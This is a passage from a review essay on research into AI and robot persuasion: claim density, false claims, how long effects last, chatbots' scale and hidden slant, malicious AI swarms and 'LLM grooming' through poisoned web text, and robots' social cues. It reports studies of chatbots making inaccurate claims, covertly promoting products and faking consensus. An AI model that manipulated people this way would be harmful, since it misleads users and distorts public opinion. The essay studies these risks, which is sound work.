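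Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to lower claim density. The normal AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, using a logarithmic scale on which every doubling counts equally. This figure applies to group averages, and individual participants varied far more. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After accounting for claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI.

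The comparison with the coached debaters fits this explanation less well. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, so the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The debaters may have chosen stronger claims, or something else about them may have compensated for making fewer.

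It is also unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. The researchers also raise the possibility that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them. The number of arguments would then be a peripheral cue, in the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, and the amount of information would persuade partly through the kind of shortcut that, according to the first view, makes faces and voices persuasive.

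### Claims that are false

People can be persuaded by a stream of claims without becoming better informed. In the experiments with expert persuaders, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

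Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that pushing a model to use more facts could make it less accurate. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. They estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would produce about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate.

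Falsehood itself does not seem to make a message more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive, although the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the other conditions, false claims also added no persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. An operator could therefore require accuracy and lose little persuasive power, provided that the model could find enough true claims to replace the false ones.

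### How long the effect lasts

Opinions that shift during a 14-minute conversation may soon shift back. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

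The remaining effect is small, but it makes it less likely that people were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. How fast the effect faded also bears on whether the AI's long messages persuaded people mainly because they had no time to think about them. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed without much thought should fade faster. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans' effect: 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

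### Persuasion through self-interest

In these experiments, the AI had to defend a position that other people had chosen. An AI that could choose what to propose might not need to change anyone's opinion about policy. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get people to do something is to show them that it benefits them, and that this is easiest to show when it is true.

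A persuader with only their own favours to offer would soon run out of mutually beneficial deals. Binder's answer is to learn what many different people want and arrange trades among them for a share of the gains. A market maker in finance similarly buys shares from people who want to sell and sells them to people who want to buy. Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Senators received seats they preferred, and Johnson gained influence over them even though many disliked and distrusted him.

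An AI could keep track of far more people and look for far more trades than a human could. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower limit on how persuasive an AI could become, since manipulation could only add to it. Honest persuasion could still be dangerous, because each person might gain from a deal while the AI or its operator gained power that none of them wanted it to have. One person's refusal would do almost nothing to prevent this.

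The argument rests on reasoning and a historical example, not an experiment. If it is right, personal data is more useful for persuasion than its small effect in the 2025 study suggests. The models in that study could use the data only to argue for a fixed position, while Binder's persuader would use it to decide what to offer. The argument applies best to choices that clearly benefit the person making them, and less well to issues like nuclear disarmament, where people get little in return for changing their minds.

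Johnson's example suggests that a persuader can succeed without being liked, but an AI is less likely to persuade people who don't believe what it tells them about their own interests. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when people thought ChatGPT was politically biased, it was less successful at persuading them to accept economists' consensus views.

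### Limits of the evidence

The link between information and persuasion is much weaker for actions than for opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, who may have needed encouragement more than facts.

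The slowed AI wrote less, replied more slowly, made fewer claims and left people feeling less understood than the normal one did. Because these differences occurred together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing an AI that wrote short messages instantly, or long ones slowly, would help show whether length or speed mattered more.

The main experiments also took place entirely in text, where a machine can deliver hundreds of words at once. Speech would remove much of that advantage, because people can't follow a voice much faster than another person can talk. A voice or a face might matter more in spoken conversation, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite large experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening made a video conversation no more persuasive.

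The participants were talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to a friend or a family doctor. They were also paid, which probably made them attend to the arguments more closely than ordinary users do. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week field experiment, people who used a chatbot for their own purposes changed their political views very little.

### Conversation as a human-like cue

Supporters of the first view can also reply, following Fogg, that these experiments never removed conversation, the most important human-like cue. Both the normal and the slowed AI took turns and answered each remark, so comparing them may show only that information matters when the machine is already a social partner.

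Some evidence supports this reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversing with a model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. But a conversation of several turns can include many more facts than a 200-word message, and it can answer the reader's own objections. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction in their smaller studies.

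In a fairer test, researchers would record the claims a chatbot makes in a conversation and give them to another person with similar views as a plain document. If the document were just as persuasive, the conversation would have added nothing beyond its content. If the conversation were more persuasive, researchers would still need to find out whether people had responded to a human-like partner or to receiving each fact when it was useful to them.

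## Two views of scale: control of mass opinion and the limits of reach

Whether a chatbot persuades people through its manner or its facts, its operator can copy what works and use it with a million people in one evening. A talented canvasser can hold only one conversation at a time and has trouble teaching the skill to others. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, even elite debaters barely improved after about eight hours of coaching.

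Some people think an operator could steer public opinion, while others expect its influence to stay small. Both groups can accept the same laboratory results, because they disagree mainly about what happens before and after the conversation.

### One persuader, many copies

Fogg saw the appeal of copying two decades before modern chatbots. His *Persuasive Technology* lists six advantages computers have over human persuaders: they are persistent, let people stay anonymous, handle huge volumes of data, work through many modalities (such as text, sound and pictures), scale easily and can be everywhere. A chatbot on a phone combines the reach of a website with a salesman's ability to converse. In 2003 a website could reach almost anyone but could hardly hold a conversation, and a salesman reached few people.

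Each extra conversation also costs very little. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put the computing cost of one political conversation at about five cents. The canvassers who competed against the AI for donations earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. Ordinary canvassing is probably cheaper, but any paid canvasser would still cost far more than five cents per conversation.

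A chatbot's operator decides what all its copies say. The chatbot follows a system prompt, standing instructions that users do not normally see, so editing one paragraph can change millions of conversations. A canvassing firm would have to retrain its staff to change its message, and some of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots from four companies on immigration and the minimum wage. In their first experiment, the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

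A shared instruction also pushes every conversation in the same direction. Canvassers differ in skill and opinion, so their individual slants partly average out, but a slant in a chatbot's system prompt does not shrink as the number of conversations grows.

Conversations with chatbots are private, so opponents may never learn what they need to rebut. Both sides can watch a television advertisement, and journalists can check it, but a chatbot user sees only one conversation and cannot tell whether someone else would have received a different answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote certain products to shoppers. Even when the researchers warned people and labelled the sponsored products, only about 35% correctly identified what the chatbot had promoted. People in all five groups were about equally likely to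 keep their chosen product instead of taking a dollar in cash, so those who were steered showed no obvious sign of regret. Product choices are probably easier to influence than political loyalties, but in either case, people who do not notice a slant have no reason to complain about it.

### Power for the suppliers of AI

If every campaign could use the same persuasive AI, none would have an advantage over the others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that the companies supplying the AI could still gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, if two parties rent the same model, but its supplier lets it argue fluently for one party's tax plan and not for the other's, only the first party can use it to promote its plan.

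Chen, Kalla and Le also warn that a malicious outsider could take control of a system people rely on for political information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that cheap persuasion might also spread power more widely, by helping small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. That benefit would depend on suppliers continuing to serve all of them on the same terms.

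### Swarms that imitate a crowd

Someone without a popular chatbot could instead fill other companies' platforms with artificial users. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can operate across platforms.

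Earlier networks of fake accounts repeated the same text on a fixed schedule, so detectors could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Each agent in a swarm could have its own photograph, slang and posting habits. The agents could map a social network to find the communities most open to a message, test many versions of it and spread the most successful ones. They could also stay in a community for years and change its conversations gradually.

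The main danger is false agreement. A hundred accounts that agree look like a hundred separate judgements, but if one operator controls them all, they carry no more information than one account. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus" and warn that it undermines the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people judging independently. The experiment by Sasaki and Inaba gives the idea only partial support, because adding a second agent that came to agree did not make the persuader clearly more effective than it was alone, though one added agent is far fewer than a crowd.

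A false crowd can also change people's behaviour without changing their opinion of the issue. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) gives the example that generals have more reason to support a coup if they expect other generals to support it. Linch concedes that AI's success in laboratory persuasion has so far had little effect on the real world.

Swarms could influence chatbots as well as people. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which an operator floods the web with text so that future language models learn from it. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed at the programs that collect training data. If the method works, an outsider could bias a chatbot without help from the company that runs it.

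Schroeder and colleagues say that these harms depend on how platforms, governments and users respond. In their example from before generative AI, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to show the limits of human operators, who are slow and expensive. AI removes those limits, but it does not by itself give a fake account an audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their identity checks as AI becomes more powerful.

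### Why an elite might want a divided public

A government that could change opinion cheaply might not want everyone to agree with it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an elite that chooses between two policies in each period. The elite's preferred policy depends on circumstances that may change. It needs the support of at least half the public, and it can pay to increase that support, but each additional percentage point costs more than the last.

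Let *H* be the value to an elite of getting its preferred policy, and *c(x)* the cost of moving support by a share *x* of the public. In a single period, the largest move worth paying for is the distance Δ at which *c(Δ) = H*. In an invented example where *H* = 1 and *c(x)* = 25*x*², Δ is 0.2. An elite with 35% support would pay for the 15 points it needs to reach 50%, but one with 25% support would not try. If better technology cuts the cost to 4*x*², Δ rises to 0.5, and reaching 50% is worth the cost from any starting point.

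An elite that looks ahead has a further reason to influence opinion, because it may want the opposite policy next year. Winning a majority for that policy would cost almost nothing if the public were evenly split, but a lot if the public overwhelmingly supported this year's policy. In Kunievsky's model, a single elite therefore never moves opinion further from an even split, and cheaper persuasion brings opinion to that split faster.

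The result changes when two opposed elites take turns in power. An evenly split public is easy for the rival to win back, so each elite has some reason to build a majority large enough to be costly to reverse. Cheaper persuasion can then make society either more or less divided.

The model explains what an elite would do with effective persuasion, but it assumes that money can buy changes in opinion and that these changes last into the next period. Those who expect mass influence to stay small doubt both assumptions.

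### Few people receive the message

Chen, Kalla and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a person must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most AI experiments test only the second step, because they pay people to take part. In two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The team then tested the first step by using advertisements on Meta's platforms to invite people to chat.

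The team spent $199.74 on advertising and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. That is about $3.63 per conversation, more than 70 times the computing cost. In a second campaign, the team offered people a dollar to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote two or more messages. The team estimated that showing this advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

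The team's cost comparison depends on assumptions that favor the chatbot. They estimate that an extra vote costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. This assumes that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world, while the video would keep only 1%. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

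Newer models have improved the second step more than the first. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment with 2025 models, chatbots raised the share of people supporting lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But a typical conversation took seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds. A voter who would watch the video might not talk to a chatbot for that long.

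In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI has made persuasion cheap and effective in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. On this account, a more persuasive model would do little to help a campaign whose messages people ignore.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of AI influence outside the laboratory. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their beliefs strongly.

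Tadepalli also points to the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots because the spending was on advertisements, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done worse without the spending.

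Foreign influence operations have done no better, according to Tadepalli. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because no one else was replying. These failures are evidence against the fear of swarms, but a company can report only the operations it detects, and the most successful ones may be harder to find.

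### Campaign contact and advertising

Election research gives another reason to doubt that more campaigning makes persuasion powerful. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on contact and advertising by American campaigns and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero.

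Contacting voters a few months before an election can look promising, but according to Mother Jones's summary of the research, the effect wears off by election day, so early contact is of little use in winning votes.

One exception was the campaign group Working America. It used early experiments to identify voters who were unusually open to persuasion, and many of them stayed that way until the election, according to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). In one state, this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. People who believe in AI's persuasive power can cite this case, because software that tests messages continuously might find such voters faster and more often. The number of persuadable voters would still limit the gain.

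Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), which found that advertising has similarly small effects regardless of its message, context, sender or audience. If persuasion by video is weak in so many circumstances, making videos more cheaply will not change much.

The field experiments show that one more contact has almost no effect on people who already know each candidate's party and have heard plenty from both sides. They do not directly test whether rival campaigns cancel each other out, because the rival's messages reach both the contacted voters and the comparison group. A chatbot could have more influence on views of an unfamiliar policy, since users may have heard little about it from anyone else.

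### Opinions that resist

Sociologists have doubted the direct power of the media since the 1950s. *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (Badouard, 2026) traces this tradition to Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, who held that people take their opinions mainly from the groups they belong to. The media influence people indirectly, through "opinion leaders" in each group who follow the news and discuss it with the others. A chatbot that argues against the views of a user's friends would therefore have to overcome the friends' influence as well.

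Badouard notes that chatbots differ from older media because they seem human and can hold personal exchanges over long periods. If a user comes to treat a chatbot as part of their social circle, it might gain some of the influence that Katz and Lazarsfeld attributed to friends and family. It could also reach people who never use it, by informing the opinion leaders they listen to. Human-likeness could therefore matter at scale even if a name or a friendly tone did little to make a single conversation more persuasive.

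Persuasion may also have a natural limit. People have studied how to persuade one another for thousands of years, and the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thinks they may already be close to that limit, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. The commentary also cites the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's warning that new communication technologies have often caused similar fears, many of which proved exaggerated. That history does not settle whether fears about AI are exaggerated, because AI can answer each person's objections in private, which broadcasters and social networks could not do.

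An operator that steers users too openly may provoke a backlash. People who thought ChatGPT was politically biased found it less persuasive, and users quickly noticed in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Customers can also leave for a competitor. These risks discourage crude steering, but they protect less against a small, consistent slant that users do not recognise.

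### Where the two views part

A simple formula shows how the disagreements fit together:

**average shift = share reached × share who discuss the topic × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts**

The average shift is the change in opinion across the whole population that an operator or campaign wants to influence. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any of them keeps the average shift small. A tenfold gain in persuasiveness leaves it unchanged if the audience shrinks to a tenth of its size.

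| Factor | Those who fear control expect | Those who stress limited reach expect |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | A popular chatbot already has a huge audience | A campaign has to compete for attention |
| Share who discuss the topic | More people will ask chatbots about news and politics | Most conversations will concern other matters |
| Effect per conversation | Large, and growing as models improve | Smaller than in experiments, because many views are settled |
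| Share of the effect that lasts | Repeated conversations will renew it | Most of it will fade before people vote |

Those who fear control of mass opinion consider the share of people reached decisive. An operator with hundreds of millions of users need not pay $3.63 to start a conversation, because the users come to it. Those who stress limited reach think the share who discuss the topic matters most, and they expect what little influence remains to fade. Neither view depends on whether AI can beat a champion debater.

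Audience size can matter more than persuasive skill. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite work by Ben Tappin showing that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. In their own experiments, the AI was less than three times as persuasive as randomly chosen laypeople. A popular chatbot can have many thousands of times the audience of an unknown one.

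The second factor may be changing. Badouard reports that looking for information is already the main use of generative AI in France. Someone who asks AI to explain a pension reform starts a conversation on the topic without a campaign arranging it. But many requests for information have nothing to do with politics, and a short factual answer may persuade less than a 14-minute argument.

The formula also covers only one conversation per person, so it must be reapplied for each further one, and the second may add less than the first. It leaves out people who hear an argument from a friend who heard it from a chatbot. It fits swarms poorly, since people may see a swarm's posts without talking to it, and each post probably has much less effect than a long conversation. The factors can also affect one another. A pleasant chatbot may attract more users, and they may share more of their opinions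 with it, so a human-like cue could increase the average shift even if it left the effect per conversation unchanged.

### Rival campaigns and a single operator

When two campaigns compete, the net change in opinion is one campaign's average shift minus the other's. If both use equally persuasive AI and reach the same voters equally often, the net change is close to zero, however much each persuades on its own. The campaigns offset each other less if one side has more money, starts earlier or finds a better audience. If each campaign reaches only its own supporters, average opinion may stay the same while the two groups move further apart.

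An operator that tilts its own chatbot faces no opposing chatbot in the same conversation, so there is no opposing effect for the formula to subtract. The operator's users still hear other views from friends, newspapers and perhaps a second chatbot, which may offset part of the tilt. Large operators with different leanings could also balance one another across the population, but their effects would add up if they all leaned the same way.

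Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that well-meaning swarms could neutralise malicious ones, because social media often rewards outrage and fear, and honest operators would be unwilling to deceive people or pretend to be someone else.

The evidence from elections is therefore mostly about campaigns. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform, and Kalla and Broockman studied candidates with well-known party labels and active opponents. A company might have more influence on an issue that voters know little about and that no opponent is campaigning on. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income for their field experiment partly because elected officials had paid it little attention. They also thought AI companies were more likely to promote policies they had a stake in than to campaign on abortion. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has studied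 basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Even on this favourable topic, eight weeks of steering had little effect.

A small average shift could still decide a close vote. In Kunievsky's model, an extra half a percentage point of support is enough to pass a policy that already has 49.5%, but not enough by itself to pass one that has 30%.

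## Do a robot's body, face and gestures change what people do?

Robots are a good test of whether human-like cues give machines influence, because a robot can stand beside someone, look them in the eye or touch their arm. In *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, Young (2021) warns that a human-like design meant to help robots communicate can also make them "dangerously persuasive".

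Most of the experiments measure compliance, meaning whether people do what a robot asks or change an answer when it suggests another. Compliance is closer to persuasion than liking is, but people can comply without changing their minds. They may do so out of politeness, or because they assume the experimenter wants them to.

### A robot in the room

In an experiment published in 2011, a humanoid robot asked people to help it with simple book-moving tasks. Some participants met the robot in person, while others saw it on a live video feed. Both groups readily greeted it and cooperated. But when it asked them to put books in a rubbish bin, an unusual request, people were more likely to comply if it was in the room. In a 2008 experiment, people who got health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack afterwards than those who got the same advice from a robot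 on video or an animated character.

*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen. When a robot and an animated character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them in much the same way. This suggests that sharing a room with the machine matters more than knowing it has a mechanical body. The survey compared the direction of the results without estimating an average effect, so it does not show how much more persuasive a robot is in person.

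*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (2022) covers 60 studies published between 2005 and 2019. Robots were generally more persuasive than leaflets, phones and other machines without social behaviour, but results were mixed when researchers compared robots with on-screen characters or people.

Physical presence is also different from human-likeness. A robot in the room is harder to ignore than a picture of one and, for most people, more novel. To find out whether its human shape matters, researchers would have to compare it with a machine that is also in the room but looks nothing like a person. A body can also be useful for practical reasons. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, reviewed 39 studies, and in 13 of them the robot physically demonstrated what people should do, such as an arm exercise.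 Someone who copies the movement may be responding to a clear demonstration rather than to the robot as a social partner.

### Gaze, gesture and voice

*Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) reports an early experiment on nonverbal behaviour. In a survival game, 32 people ranked objects by how useful they would be in a desert, and a robot then suggested changes to the ranking. The robot used an expressive voice, bodily cues (gaze, gestures and moving closer), both or neither. People followed more of its suggestions when it used nonverbal cues, and the bodily cues had more effect than the voice. The suggestions were the same in every version, so the cues caused the difference, but the experiment was too small to measure their effect precisely.

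Later work mostly agrees that a robot is more persuasive when it speaks, looks at people and reacts to them. The effect of gestures is less consistent. Researchers tested a storytelling robot that used gaze, gestures or both. According to the 2022 review, one report found that the two cues strengthened each other, while another found no such interaction.

Some cues also carry information. In one experiment, people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when its movements showed nervousness and fear. They may have reacted to the robot as a social being, or taken its apparent fear as a sign that the danger was real.

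In the 2023 meta-analyses by Xu and colleagues, social cues had small overall effects on social presence and trust, but a robot's face and movements had medium to large effects. This fits the survival game, where bodily cues mattered more than the voice, though social presence and trust are not the same as persuasion.

### Friendly talk before an exercise

What a robot says about itself and its user can matter even when its body stays the same. In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues had the humanoid robot Pepper lead 90 people in a dull wrist exercise. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and the session ended automatically after 30 wrist turns. Before the exercise, Pepper had a short conversation with each person, in which it asked three questions. The topic varied by group, but Pepper's instructions and encouragement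 afterwards were the same for everyone.

| Pepper's opening conversation | People | Average wrist turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts about itself, local transport and the weather | 22 | 15.1 |
| Its expertise, including that physiotherapists had programmed it | 20 | 19.5 |
| Interest in the person's feelings | 28 | 24.9 |
| Exercise preferences it claimed to share with the person | 20 | 25.3 |

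When the robot showed an interest in people's feelings, they did almost 10 more wrist turns, an increase of about 1.2 standard deviations. When it claimed to share their preferences, the increase was slightly larger. Both increases were statistically significant. The gain from claiming expertise was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect.

Something besides friendliness may have contributed to the effect of the friendly conversations. When Pepper asked about people's feelings, it also told them the exercise would be easy and fun, whereas in the neutral conversation it did not mention exercise. Talking about exercise probably does not explain the whole difference, since the expert version also mentioned it and had less effect.

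The four groups gave Pepper similar ratings for likeability and credibility, and people who liked it more did not exercise more. This counts against the idea that cues work by making people like a machine. Winkle and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires partly explain these results, since some participants found it strange to rate a machine's honesty. But some earlier experiments they summarise also found that people's ratings of a robot did not match their behaviour. In one, a robot's mistakes lowered people's opinion of it without making them less willing to carry out its unusual requests.

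Unfriendly robots can also influence people. The 2022 review reports that negative feedback from a robot, such as disapproval of someone's energy use, can increase compliance. In one of the exercise studies reviewed by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, a robot motivated people by taunting them about whether they could manage the exercise. These findings suggest that people respond socially to robots, but they do not support the narrower claim that warmth is what persuades them.

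### Pressure from a group of robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in groups to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but the other members of each participant's group were Asch's assistants, and on two-thirds of the trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave that answer too on about a third of those trials.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots. They assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three human assistants, or with three Nao robots, which are humanoids 58 centimetres tall. The robots had individual voices and eye colours, and they sometimes turned to look at the participant after answering. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots and called them Snap, Crackle and Pop.

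The adults made many more mistakes when the human assistants answered wrongly, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect on adults. The estimated effect was a slight improvement in accuracy, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as strong as the human group's.

Children responded differently. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, who did the task either alone or with the robots. When the robots answered wrongly, the children with them were right about 75% of the time, compared with 87% for children working alone. Of the mistakes they made with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answer. The children did no worse when the robots answered correctly, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

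Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, told Digital Trends that children of this age still suspend disbelief with dolls and puppets, and so see a robot as a social character. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The children may also have assumed that an adult who brought three robots into their school expected the robots to be right. No group of children faced human assistants, so the experiment does not show whether robots influence children as strongly as other children would.

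Vollmer and colleagues see the adult result as a challenge to the "computers are social actors" theory, which predicts an automatic response in everyone. But their test made it unusually hard for robots to influence adults, because the robots' answers were obviously wrong and adults may not see small robots as peers. The 2022 review describes two other experiments that did find peer pressure from robots, one in which the robots' behaviour was synchronised and one that mixed robots with people. Adults also follow a robot's advice more when a task is difficult, which may simply be a sensible use of a second opinion.

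Using more robots does not reliably increase influence either. In the experiments reported in *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024), 73 participants were more receptive to one robot than to a group. The Nao robot was also more persuasive than Pepper, which is about twice as tall.

### A robot in charge

If people respond to robots as they do to other people, a robot with authority should be more persuasive than one without it. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat tested this with the robot Pepper in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021). According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, they randomly divided 32 people aged 18 to 41 into two groups. Pepper ran the experiment for one group, while for the other a human researcher was in charge and Pepper was there to help the participant.

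Each participant did a set of three tasks twice. According to OpenGov Asia, Pepper offered money for correct answers in one round and took money away for wrong answers in the other. This let the researchers separate formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which comes from control over rewards and penalties. Pepper was generally less persuasive as the experimenter than as a helper. Saunderson and Nejat recommend that robots act as peers and offer positive incentives.

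People may have felt that a robot had no right to be in charge of them. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* also suggests that men may be more defiant towards an authoritative robot because they see it as a threat to their status. But Saunderson was absent only when Pepper was in charge, so the helper may have been more persuasive because a human researcher had introduced it and appeared to vouch for it.

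The result counts against a simple version of Fogg's claim that people defer to a machine that takes on a social role. A role may give a robot influence only if people accept that a robot should have that role.

### Which features work most consistently

The 2022 review is the broadest comparison of what makes robots persuasive. It groups the results by the feature that researchers varied.

| Feature | Result across the studies |
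|---|---|
| Speech, gaze and other interactive behaviour | Usually increases compliance, though gestures have only marginal effects |
| A more human-like personality | No consistent effect |
| The robot's apparent gender | One early study found that people responded more to a robot of the opposite gender, but a later one did not fully confirm it |
| A more difficult task | People follow the robot's advice more |
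| Techniques from human persuasion | More than half had at least a marginal effect |

Results are most consistent for what a robot can do and the situation in which people meet it. They are much less consistent for its character, partly because researchers test the same idea in very different ways. To make a robot credible, for example, one team gave it practical knowledge, another gave it a title and a third changed its face. If only one of these works, it is hard to tell whether credibility made the difference or something else about that design did.

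The review tallies the results of individual studies and does not combine them into an average effect. Small experiments therefore count as much as large ones, and several "marginal" effects may be due to chance.

Some of the successful techniques do not need a human-like machine. In the foot-in-the-door technique, a persuader makes a small request first because people who agree to it are more likely to accept a larger one later. The review lists this among the techniques that work for robots, along with returning favours. A plain website can also start with a small request, so the technique's success is weak evidence that a face or body helps. To show that, researchers would have to find that the technique worked better for a more human-like robot.

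### When human-likeness backfires

The best-known reason to avoid a very human-like design is the uncanny valley. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human. At that point they would seem eerie, and people would like them much less. Liking would rise again only when a robot became indistinguishable from a person. Mori based the idea on personal experience and conjecture, not data.

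*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots for human-likeness and likeability on the same standard questionnaire. Liking rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the human-likeness scale. The analysis did not find the drop in liking that Mori's uncanny valley predicts, but it could hardly have found one, because almost none of the robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness. A third of the ratings were of Nao, which is clearly a robot. Mori also expected movement to deepen the valley, but movement did not change the relationship between human-likeness and liking.

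Even the rising part of the curve is weak evidence about persuasion. Human-likeness explained only about 5% of the differences in liking between samples, and the robots also differed in size, purpose and behaviour. An eerie robot could still persuade people in some situations, as the robot that acted frightened hurried them out of a building.

A human-like design can also make a robot less persuasive. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on robots as shop assistants. When a robot was trying to sell something, a human-like design made it seem less sincere, which affected customers' attitudes and behaviour. The paper explains this with "persuasion knowledge", people's understanding of how and why others try to influence them. A robot that seems more like a human salesperson may make customers as wary as they would be of one.

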